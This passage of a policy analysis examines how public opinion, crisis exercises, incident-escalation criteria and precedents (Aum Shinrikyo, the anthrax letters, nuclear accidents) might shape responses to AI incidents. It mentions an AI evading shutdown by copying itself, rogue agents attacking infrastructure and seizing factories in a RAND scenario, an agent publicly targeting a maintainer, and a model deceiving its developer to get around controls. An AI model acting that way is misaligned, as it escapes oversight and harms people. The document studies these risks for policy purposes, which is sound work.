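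Support for a specific rule depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported immediately pausing the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only option may prefer something milder.

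In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams.

Some rules were popular before the breach. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June and found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute advocates AI regulation, and its choice of question may have raised the figure. Even so, the AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared in July, matched a preference voters had already expressed, which fits the rival hypothesis.

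In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent also supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted careful development, but they split almost evenly on whether the technology industry, state governments or Congress should oversee it.

It is less clear that AI changes how people vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither party. A party with no advantage on an issue has less reason to campaign on it. Ortutay and Sanders also note that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections, so the AI issue that reached voters most directly did not depend on any of the four incidents. Votes in Congress are a separate matter, as Kahn's finding of lower average support for disaster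 bills illustrates.

### What would change a sceptic's mind

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. It asked them how future events would change their views. The concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent, while the sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, put it at about 0.1 per cent.

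The sceptics expected evidence of AI's capabilities to change this estimate more than actual harm would. They expected to raise it from 0.10 to only 0.25 per cent if a series of worsening AI incidents killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. If evaluators instead found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown, they expected to raise it to 1 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains why the change looks so small:

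*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.*

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A rise from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent implies a ratio of about 2.5. Someone who started at 20 per cent and applied the same ratio would end at 38 per cent, so the two people's estimates would still be far apart even though they agreed on the strength of the evidence.

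These forecasts do not show that sceptics would oppose new rules. A person could think extinction very unlikely and still want to ban open-weight models after one helped terrorists kill 100,000 people. People may also misjudge how they would react to such an event, and the sceptics were not legislators.

Some people who hope a warning shot will bring action propose asking officials beforehand which event would convince them and getting them to commit to a response. This would make the event harder to explain away and give officials a ready-made proposal of the kind Kingdon described.

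### Crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. In most of the exercises, participants play the president's senior national security advisers. They hear about a crisis and recommend a response, then do both again after the crisis changes. RAND researcher Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025.

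*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise run four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were reported worldwide, and players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking control of factories.

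In the first turn, players discussed a different response for each suspect. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. A rogue agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close help at the same time. Players also identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

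These discussions are good evidence that the type of incident determines the response. The deaths and damage in the first turn were the same whichever suspect the players considered, so severity cannot explain the differences in their responses. But only the rogue-agent version, not the Chinese or terrorist one, continued into a second turn, and by then the damage was worse.

Once players knew that agents were responsible, they wanted ways to strike back, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every run they considered international cooperation vital, and they suggested setting up a back channel to China in advance. This cooperation would be for containing a threat, which is far short of pooling AI development. Some players in every run also wanted plans for rapidly developing AI for cyberdefence. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans,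 none of which is a training halt or compute licensing. This weakens the case for expecting a breakout to stop AI development, although advisers in the first week of an emergency have little reason to discuss laws that would take months to pass.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. A central issue was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is closer to a sector rule than to an open-weights ban. Because the release was accidental, the scenario only partly matches terrorist misuse.

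In European exercises, governments' ties to the domestic AI industry complicated their response to cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the state had funded its developer. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a national asset. Officials also depended on the company's account of the risks. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model with similar abilities appeared, and officials lost the leverage they had had over a single company. The incident was a cyberattack throughout, but the government's stake in the company and the arrival of an open-weight model changed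 what officials could do.

Role-play leaves out much of what determines a real response. Players do not face voters, lawsuits or the consequences of a wrong decision. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts, and only one run was played entirely by current or former officials. Smith and colleagues describe the main themes of the discussions but do not count how many players favoured each response. RAND designed the exercises to find gaps in American preparations, and their results are not forecasts of what a president would do.

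The rules of a game can also limit what it measures. *Red Kraken*, a game from the Washington research institute CSIS, is about Chinese cyberattacks on American transport. Each side placed tokens on targets, and the side with three more tokens won the move. This scoring shows where each side concentrates its effort, but not whether the government would impose sanctions or regulate AI companies afterwards.

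### Testing criteria on ten incidents

The European officials spent time debating whether they were facing a crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found that such thresholds were missing for loss of control. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases, using the regulations in force in April 2026.

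An assessor applying the criteria first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it falls within scope. Three kinds of event then trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of model weights from a developer's systems, and loss of developer control. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that no single organisation can see the whole path to harm. For other incidents, the assessor looks for a pattern of related cases and considers how severe the harm is, how far it spreads across borders and whether it is reversible, though a near miss can still produce an alert.

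Five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. An AI-assisted espionage campaign by a state-sponsored group qualified for escalation at once. An incident in which an AI agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code qualified only for an alert. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no international response under the criteria, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This supports the earlier concern that a hidden AI role could keep a terrorist attack from becoming an AI issue. The sample is small and includes no market crash. The team that wrote the criteria also applied them, so other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

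Gomez and colleagues left out intent and novelty, two features that seem to matter a great deal to the public and to players in exercises. They excluded intent because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours and do not need it to decide whether to coordinate. The World Health Organization's rules similarly require countries to report certain diseases whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. They excluded novelty because an incident can be new without being serious. Governments could therefore raise the alarm in the same way for every type of incident and wait to choose between retaliation and cooperation until they know who is responsible.

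Existing laws would miss some early warnings. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 usually require a report only after harm has occurred. Under the California law, the removal of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, so this kind of rogue agent would have to be reported even if it hurt no one. A developer might not have to report a model that gave a terrorist useful advice about a pathogen, because it could see the conversation but not what the terrorist did next. Gomez and colleagues also argue that developers have the least incentive to report what they see.

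## The Aum Shinrikyo attacks and the 2001 anthrax letters

The closest precedents for terrorist misuse of an AI model are attacks in which non-state attackers used weapons that take scientific skill to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Japan and the United States responded differently, partly because Japan soon identified the attackers.

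### From Matsumoto to Tokyo

Aum's attempts to use biological weapons also show that a weapon that does not work makes a poor focusing event, however alarming the intention behind it. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) mentions an unsuccessful anthrax attack in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, in 1993. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the sect's failed biological programme has received far less attention than its chemical attacks.

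Between November 1993 and the end of 1994, the sect built and ran a plant to produce sarin, according to a list of the criminal cases from ICSA, an association that studies cults. On 27 June 1994, members released the gas in Matsumoto. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives seven deaths and more than 500 injuries. Some later accounts give eight, because a woman left in a coma by the gas died in 2008. Police first suspected an innocent local man, and parliament passed no law on sarin in the months that followed.

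By March 1995 police had linked Aum to chemical weapons and were preparing to raid its premises. On 20 March, before the raids began, Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack eventually killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Aum Shinrikyo used sarin in both Matsumoto and Tokyo, but only the Tokyo attack led to legislation. This was partly because the Tokyo attack injured about ten times as many people and struck the capital's transport system. Attribution probably mattered too. In the summer of 1994, after the Matsumoto attack, nobody had publicly established that a terrorist group could make sarin, so the government had no group to act against and no obvious gap in the law to close.

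### Japan's response

Japan enacted a chemical weapons law on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the Tokyo attack. Officials had probably begun work on it before the attack, because Japan needed a domestic law to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries had begun signing in 1993. *Chemical Weapons*, a page from Japan's economy and industry ministry (METI), explains that the law put this treaty into effect. The treaty bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants. The attack did change the timetable. Japan brought its controls on sarin and some other chemicals into force on 5 May 1995, two years before the treaty took effect, and ratified the treaty that September.

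In April 1995, parliament also passed the Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances, which banned producing, possessing, importing or using sarin. The law also banned holding chemicals or equipment with the intention of making the gas, so police could now intervene before anyone had produced a weapon.

Measures against the sect itself took longer. In October 1995 a Tokyo court ordered Aum dissolved as a religious corporation, ruling that it had abandoned its religious purpose and endangered the public by setting up a sarin plant. Aum lost its legal status and its assets, but its followers could still worship together. Parliament then revised the law on religious corporations. Kisala's *Living in a Post-Aum World* links this change to the promise of preventing another Aum. The revised law required all religious corporations to give the authorities more information about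 their finances, although almost none had any connection with the attacks.

The government failed to ban Aum. In July 1996 the Public Security Investigation Agency, a domestic intelligence service, asked to outlaw the group under the Anti-Subversive Activities Law of 1952, which no government had ever used against an organisation. In a newspaper poll of November 1995, nearly 80 per cent of respondents supported outlawing the sect, according to The Japan Times' *Confessions, cooperation helped Aum evade Antisubversive Law* (1997).

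An independent commission decided whether to ban Aum, and had to consider whether the sect had a political motive, had acted as a group, and was likely to attack again. The Japan Times' *Commission preserves Aum Shinrikyo from ban* (1997) reports that the commission's seven members unanimously refused a ban on 31 January 1997. They accepted the political motive and the group action, but found too little evidence of future danger. The law required a clear danger of an attack fairly soon, not just a vague fear, and by then police had arrested the leaders and the sect was bankrupt. The attack had thousands of victims and a known culprit, and a statute was ready for use, but Aum escaped a ban because the statute required proof of future danger.

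Aum began to rebuild, and by August 1997 it had 26 facilities, about 500 live-in followers and about 5,000 other followers, according to The Japan Times' *Aum regaining strength, surveillance operation reveals* (1997). Over the next two years its members moved into small towns, where residents campaigned against them. In December 1999 parliament passed a law that lets the agency monitor any organisation responsible for indiscriminate mass murder within the previous ten years. Officers can inspect a monitored group's buildings without a warrant, as The Japan Times' *Aum's request to end surveillance is rejected* (2001) explains. The law gives more weight to past crimes, so the agency no longer had to prove that another attack was near.

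In January 2000 the commission that had refused the ban approved three years of surveillance, the longest period the law allowed. It cited the continuing influence of the sect's founder, Shoko Asahara, according to The Japan Times' *Aum put under surveillance* (2000). The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022) records a seventh renewal in January 2021. Japan therefore took nearly five years to adopt the power it has used longest against the group. An assessment of its response after the first few months would have covered only the rules on chemicals and the loss of the sect's legal status.

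### The American response to Tokyo

In 1996 Congress created a programme to train and equip police, firefighters and medical staff for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, with plans to cover 120 cities. It is often called Nunn-Lugar-Domenici, after its Senate sponsors. Sam Nunn's staff had investigated Aum for Senate hearings the year before. The programme placed no new limits on who could obtain dangerous materials.

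The Tokyo attack also came up in the Senate's debate on ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had signed in January 1993. Supporters said the treaty would require every member to outlaw private production of chemical weapons, which would give police grounds to act early. Opponents replied that a secretive sect could make sarin even if its government had signed the treaty. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997. Each side used the attack to support a position it already held, much as Birkland's account of policy entrepreneurs would predict.

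American controls on pathogens began with an incident in which nobody was hurt. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection by posing as the head of a laboratory. According to Morse, the supplier grew suspicious when Harris complained about slow delivery. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

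A review then found that federal rules restricted access to dangerous plant and animal pathogens but not to human ones. A committee that Morse co-chaired designed a remedy, and Congress included it in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. The Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) presents that act as a response to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a truck bombing that involved no pathogen. A biological control thus became law through a policy window opened by a different kind of attack, which favours the rival hypothesis.

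The 1996 act led to the select agent rules, which restrict access to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The first list had 42 entries. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, if they sent or received anything on the list, but not if they only kept what they already had.

### The anthrax letters and the control of pathogens

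The letters of autumn 2001 caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. The FBI concluded years later that an American army scientist had sent the letters. Early in the investigation, the FBI asked the CDC for the names of all laboratories that held anthrax bacteria, especially the Ames strain found in the victims. Morse explains that the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it covered only laboratories that had transferred the bacteria since 1997.

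Congress first tightened the rules through the USA Patriot Act of 26 October 2001, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The act also barred several groups from handling select agents, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism.

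The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 closed the gap that the FBI had found. Laboratories already had to register to transfer a select agent, and now they also had to register to possess or use one. The FBI began to check everyone who wanted access. Facilities had to write security plans and report any theft or loss. The Department of Agriculture gained similar powers over pathogens that threaten crops and livestock. Organisations that broke the rules could face fines of up to $500,000 per violation.

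### Spending on biodefence

The larger change was in spending. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) puts federal funding at $1.3 billion in the 2001 budget year, $5.0 billion in 2002 and $7.2 billion in 2004. The health department's share rose from $324 million to nearly $3 billion in the first year. Less than 2 per cent of the money went on preventing anyone from developing or acquiring biological weapons. Most of it paid for drugs, vaccines, detection and preparedness. For example, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a bill that President Bush signed in January 2002 provided $2.9 billion, including $1.1 billion for measures such as disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity.

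These totals overstate how much the government spent on countering terrorism alone. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence from the 2001 to the 2014 budget year, including the amount requested for 2014. Only $13.9 billion of that was for programmes devoted solely to biodefence. The rest also served goals such as research on infectious disease and readiness for natural disasters. The label "biodefence" may have helped public health officials get money they had long wanted.

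BioWatch, a network of air samplers that began operating in 2003, is devoted solely to biodefence. Staff remove filters from samplers in 30 cities and test them for pathogens, which can take up to 36 hours. The network cost $87 million in 2014 (WUSF, 2015). It produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014 (Alabama Public Radio, 2015), and government auditors could not establish whether it would detect a real attack. The Department of Homeland Security later tried to develop a replacement, but GAO's *Biodefense* found that the technologies were still at an early stage. The department put the project on hold (Defense Daily, *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*).

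Under Project BioShield, which became law in July 2004, the government promised to buy treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches, because drug companies had little reason to develop them. It could sign a contract for a product that still needed up to ten years of development, and pay up to half the price before delivery as the company reached agreed milestones.

Congress set aside $5.593 billion for the programme's first ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* shows that the government committed about $3.3 billion of this to purchases, while Congress cancelled or moved the remaining $2.3 billion, including $137 million that went to pandemic influenza. The first contract, worth $879 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, but the government ended it in 2006 after the company missed a milestone. Later contracts added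 vaccines and treatments to the national stockpile, and $1.1 billion of the money went on smallpox, which no terrorist was known to have used in an attack.

### Separating the letters from 11 September

The first anthrax diagnosis came about three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the two events influenced the same Congress and the same budget. A few measures clearly followed from the letters. The Postal Service received $1.265 billion in biodefence money between 2001 and 2005, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent $20 million cleaning up anthrax on Capitol Hill. The requirement to register stored pathogens closed a gap that investigators found while looking for the sender.

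Other measures would very probably have happened without the letters, including most of the Patriot Act and the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 federal organisations. Biodefence grew out of both the hijackings and the letters. The hijackings created a sense of emergency and brought officials together under the name of homeland security, and *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes how those officials took up biodefence after the letters.

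Official accounts differ on when and why the expansion of laboratories for dangerous pathogens began. GAO's 2009 report says that it began in response to the letters. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) attributes the increased attention and funding to both events. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) says that the expansion began in the 1990s and accelerated after the letters.

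The Tokyo attack killed more people than the anthrax letters and injured far more, but six years later the United States was still spending only $1.3 billion on biological threats. The comparison is loose, because the attack happened abroad and the weapon was chemical, but it suggests that a modest death toll from an exotic weapon did not by itself lead to spending on the scale of 2002. The letters might have led to that spending even without 11 September, because they reached the Senate and frightened anyone who opened post, but it is not possible to tell from the evidence.

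### The group, the material and the defences

Governments can respond to a chemical or biological attack by acting against the attackers, restricting the material they used, or preparing for the next attack. They can only act against attackers they have identified. Japan identified Aum Shinrikyo within days, and the group had buildings, money and thousands of members. American officials spent years looking for the sender of the anthrax letters and finally blamed one government employee, so there was no organisation to dissolve or watch. Restricting materials and funding defences don't require knowing who the attacker was, so the United States could do both while the investigation continued.

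Japan used all three approaches but focused on the group and the chemicals. In Jiji Press' *1995 Aum Shinrikyo Sarin Gas Attack Turning Point for SDF* (2025), Katsumi Nakamura, who led the decontamination of a Tokyo station, calls the attack a turning point for Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces. He warns that the sense of crisis is fading.

Restrictions on materials apply even to people whom nobody yet suspects, but they cover only stocks that someone controls. They work best for smallpox, which no longer circulates in nature. A trained person can isolate many other select agents from soil or animals, so the rules may create a false sense of security. According to Morse, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none of thefts. Without comparable records from before the rules, nobody can tell how many thefts they prevented. Governments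 would have even less control over AI weights that people had already downloaded.

Defences can help against an unknown attacker, and sometimes against natural disease. Funding them also gives the institutions that depend on the money a reason to protect it after public fear subsides. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level grew from 120 to 474 in universities and from 19 to 73 in companies. Spending did eventually fall. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated that bioterrorism programmes would receive about 13 per cent of a $12.9 billion health security budget in 2017, or roughly $1.7 billion.

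Germany's case shows how much a country's response depended on whether it had been attacked and what laws it already had. Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no real letters, and it passed no new biosecurity law. Morse, drawing on work by the researcher Jonathan Tucker, explains that Germany treated bioterrorism as part of the wider problem of infectious disease. It relied on safety laws dating back to 1900, which already required scientists to hold a licence to work with dangerous pathogens.

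### More laboratories and costlier research

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have four safety levels. Level 3 covers agents such as anthrax that can cause lethal airborne infections, and level 4 covers agents such as Ebola. For most of the previous 50 years, only two American organisations had level 4 laboratories. By June 2009 there were seven such laboratories, and GAO expected the number to reach 13. The number of registered level 3 laboratories rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, and the two levels together reached 1,495 in 2010. Laboratories that held no select agents did not have to register, so the true totals were higher.

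Oversight did not keep pace. Between 2004 and 2008, the CDC programme that inspected these laboratories grew from 25 to 28 inspectors, while its budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. GAO found no government-wide assessment of how many laboratories the country needed, because each agency had planned for its own purposes.

More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. If each independently has a probability *p* of a serious accident in a year, the probability of at least one accident among *n* laboratories is

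*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

With an illustrative *p* of 0.1 per cent, the probability is 34 per cent for 415 laboratories and 74 per cent for 1,362. The White House science office disputed both the expansion and the claim that it had increased the overall risk. GAO replied that better safety equipment lowers *p* but not to zero, so each new laboratory still adds some risk. But the national risk in this example would have fallen if new equipment had cut *p* by more than two-thirds at every laboratory. Expansion also gave more people access to dangerous material. The number with CDC approval to work with select agents rose from 8,335 to 10,365 in the same four years, which is troubling if the attacker was one of the government's own scientists.

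The effect on legitimate research is less clear. A study led by Elizabeth Casman compared the number of scientific papers published for each million dollars of funding, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Morse gives the figures, including those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select agent rules that served as a control:

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
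|---|---|---|
| **Anthrax** | 17 | 3 |
| **Ebola** | 14 | 6 |
| ***Klebsiella* (unregulated)** | 26 | 17 |

The cost per paper therefore rose 5.7-fold for anthrax, 2.3-fold for Ebola and 1.5-fold for the control. Dividing by the control's increase leaves an unexplained rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Security rules probably account for some of this, but the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories may also contribute. A sudden increase in funding can also reduce the number of papers per dollar. The total number of papers on the two regulated pathogens rose, so the rules did not stop the research.

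Researchers complained mainly about time, paperwork and money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent of those working with select agents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent had spent research funds on security. A few well-known scientists gave up the work. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes how the early prosecutions frightened others. Even so, 93.4 per cent of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous agents, which addressed a common complaint that the rules treated every listed pathogen alike.

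### No joint control of biology

Neither attack led governments to place dangerous biological research under shared control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members had been negotiating an inspection system since 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, two months before the first letters. In December, after the letters had killed five people, it still opposed the draft and proposed ending the negotiations.

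More limited cooperation continued. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls, had supplied the starting point for the American list of select agents. The World Health Organization added security guidance to its laboratory manual in 2004, and the Pentagon paid for research that employed former weapons scientists abroad. But the State Department received only $316 million of the $48.3 billion that the United States spent or requested to counter biological threats from budget year 2001 to 2008.

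The Aum Shinrikyo attacks and the anthrax letters gave governments little reason to go beyond domestic measures. Each government could restrict its own laboratories, buy vaccines and pursue suspects without a rival's help. Neither case suggested that another country's legitimate research was about to cause a disaster at home.

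## Nuclear power accidents

Like a rogue AI agent, a reactor that melts down escapes its operators' control without anyone intending harm. The best-known accidents were at Three Mile Island (United States, 1979), Chernobyl (Soviet Union, 1986) and Fukushima (Japan, 2011). People had no terrorist group or foreign enemy to blame, so they blamed the operators, the regulators and the technology itself.

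### Three Mile Island and industry self-regulation

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public, yet *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

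President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It traced those mistakes to poor training, confusing control rooms and complacency at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Kemeny's commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept all five and gave their chair more power.

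The NRC also stopped granting operating licences to new plants. It allowed low-power tests again in February 1980 and full-power operation that August. This pause is the nuclear industry's closest equivalent to a halt on AI training, because it held back new reactors while most existing ones kept running. It lasted less than 18 months, and the Kemeny Commission did not recommend a longer one.

The electricity companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to Carter's panel. But INPO's founders told the NRC that they had seen the need for it in April and May 1979, months before the panel reported. They admitted that the industry had treated complying with regulations as if it were the same as being safe.

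INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other plants. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how the institute also monitors performance data and tells owners where their plants fall short. In slides, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes the institute's influence partly to chief executives' involvement and to confidential numerical grades that affect insurance rates. The blogger Devanney emphasises the Price-Anderson Act, which made the owners of American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. Each company therefore had a financial reason to care how the others ran their plants.

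Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member of INPO, and the country has had no comparable accident since 1979. This record can't be credited to INPO alone, because the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period. INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes government efforts to loosen nuclear safety rules so that companies can build plants faster, partly to power AI.

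*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry bodies like INPO could help reduce the risks of frontier AI. But in 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could show one another their weaknesses without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and no law makes them pay for one another's accidents.

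### Chernobyl and the agreements that followed

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine could briefly supply power during a blackout. They switched off safety systems and withdrew most of the control rods, and a power surge blew the reactor apart. Burning graphite helped carry radioactive material across much of Europe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Experts advising it at first mainly blamed the operators, but in 1992 they revised their report to put more weight on flaws in the reactor's design.

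After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union did not officially inform the IAEA for two days, and by then Swedish air monitors had detected the radiation. Western European governments were angry about the delay. That September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and another on helping a country after an accident. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that fifty countries signed them immediately.

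Much of the treaties' text existed before Chernobyl. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 GAO briefing for Congress, reports that the United States tried from 1981 to 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a convention on emergency response. Many of those countries thought a convention would intrude on their national affairs and accepted only voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1984 and 1985. After the accident, about 160 government experts turned the guidelines into two treaties in under a month. This is an international example of what Kingdon calls a policy window.

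The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) requires a government to notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then whatever it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. This duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, a phrase the convention does not define. France and Italy feared that a government could delay, as the Soviet Union had, by deciding that its accident was not significant.

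The Netherlands proposed that countries also report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. The conference referred this and other proposals for stronger rules to a later meeting. American officials opposed a numerical threshold because a government would have to do complicated calculations in the first hours, when it would know least about the accident. Drafters of a similar agreement on AI would face the same choice between a vague trigger that governments can evade and a precise one that they cannot apply in time.

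Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted to go further and have inspectors enforce compulsory safety standards. One suggested model was the IAEA's existing inspections, which countries had accepted as a check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The United States and many other members objected that a similar system for safety would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and set standards at the lowest level all members would accept.

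The IAEA expanded its voluntary reviews instead. A team of experts spends about three weeks at a plant, but only if the government invites it. Its advice is confidential and not binding. Five years after Chernobyl, these teams had reviewed only 15 per cent of the world's operating power reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991).

A treaty on preventing accidents took much longer to agree than the treaties on responding to them. The IAEA's members called for one in September 1991, and experts met seven times before a conference of more than 80 countries agreed the text in June 1994, according to a document sent to the U.S. Congress. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) requires its members to license nuclear plants, keep their regulators separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, and report on their progress at least every three years for other members to review.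 If a plant cannot meet the standards, its government should plan to close it, but may consider the country's energy needs when deciding how soon. The convention leaves responsibility for safety with each state and creates no international inspectors.

In May 1989, plant operators from both sides of the Cold War divide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow and modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* explains. Every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant now belongs to it. Members share their experience of faults and review one another's plants, aiming in the long term to review each reactor at least once every six years, according to the IAEA's *Multinational networks among operators*. WANO is not a regulator and has no direct ties to governments.

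None of these arrangements let an international body own a reactor or shut one down. Chernobyl did not revive the post-war plans for international control of atomic energy. Most governments still considered nuclear power essential, and IAEA head Hans Blix said that there was "no mood of dismantling" it. Governments could also reduce the danger without sharing control, by fixing the Soviet reactor design and improving their own plants. Joint control would therefore have made them only a little safer and much less independent.

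### Reactor building after Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the growth of nuclear power before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. Growth slowed most in democracies. After allowing for each country's long-run trend, the yearly increase in operating reactors fell by about 1.0 per country in 15 democracies and by 0.3 in the other 19.

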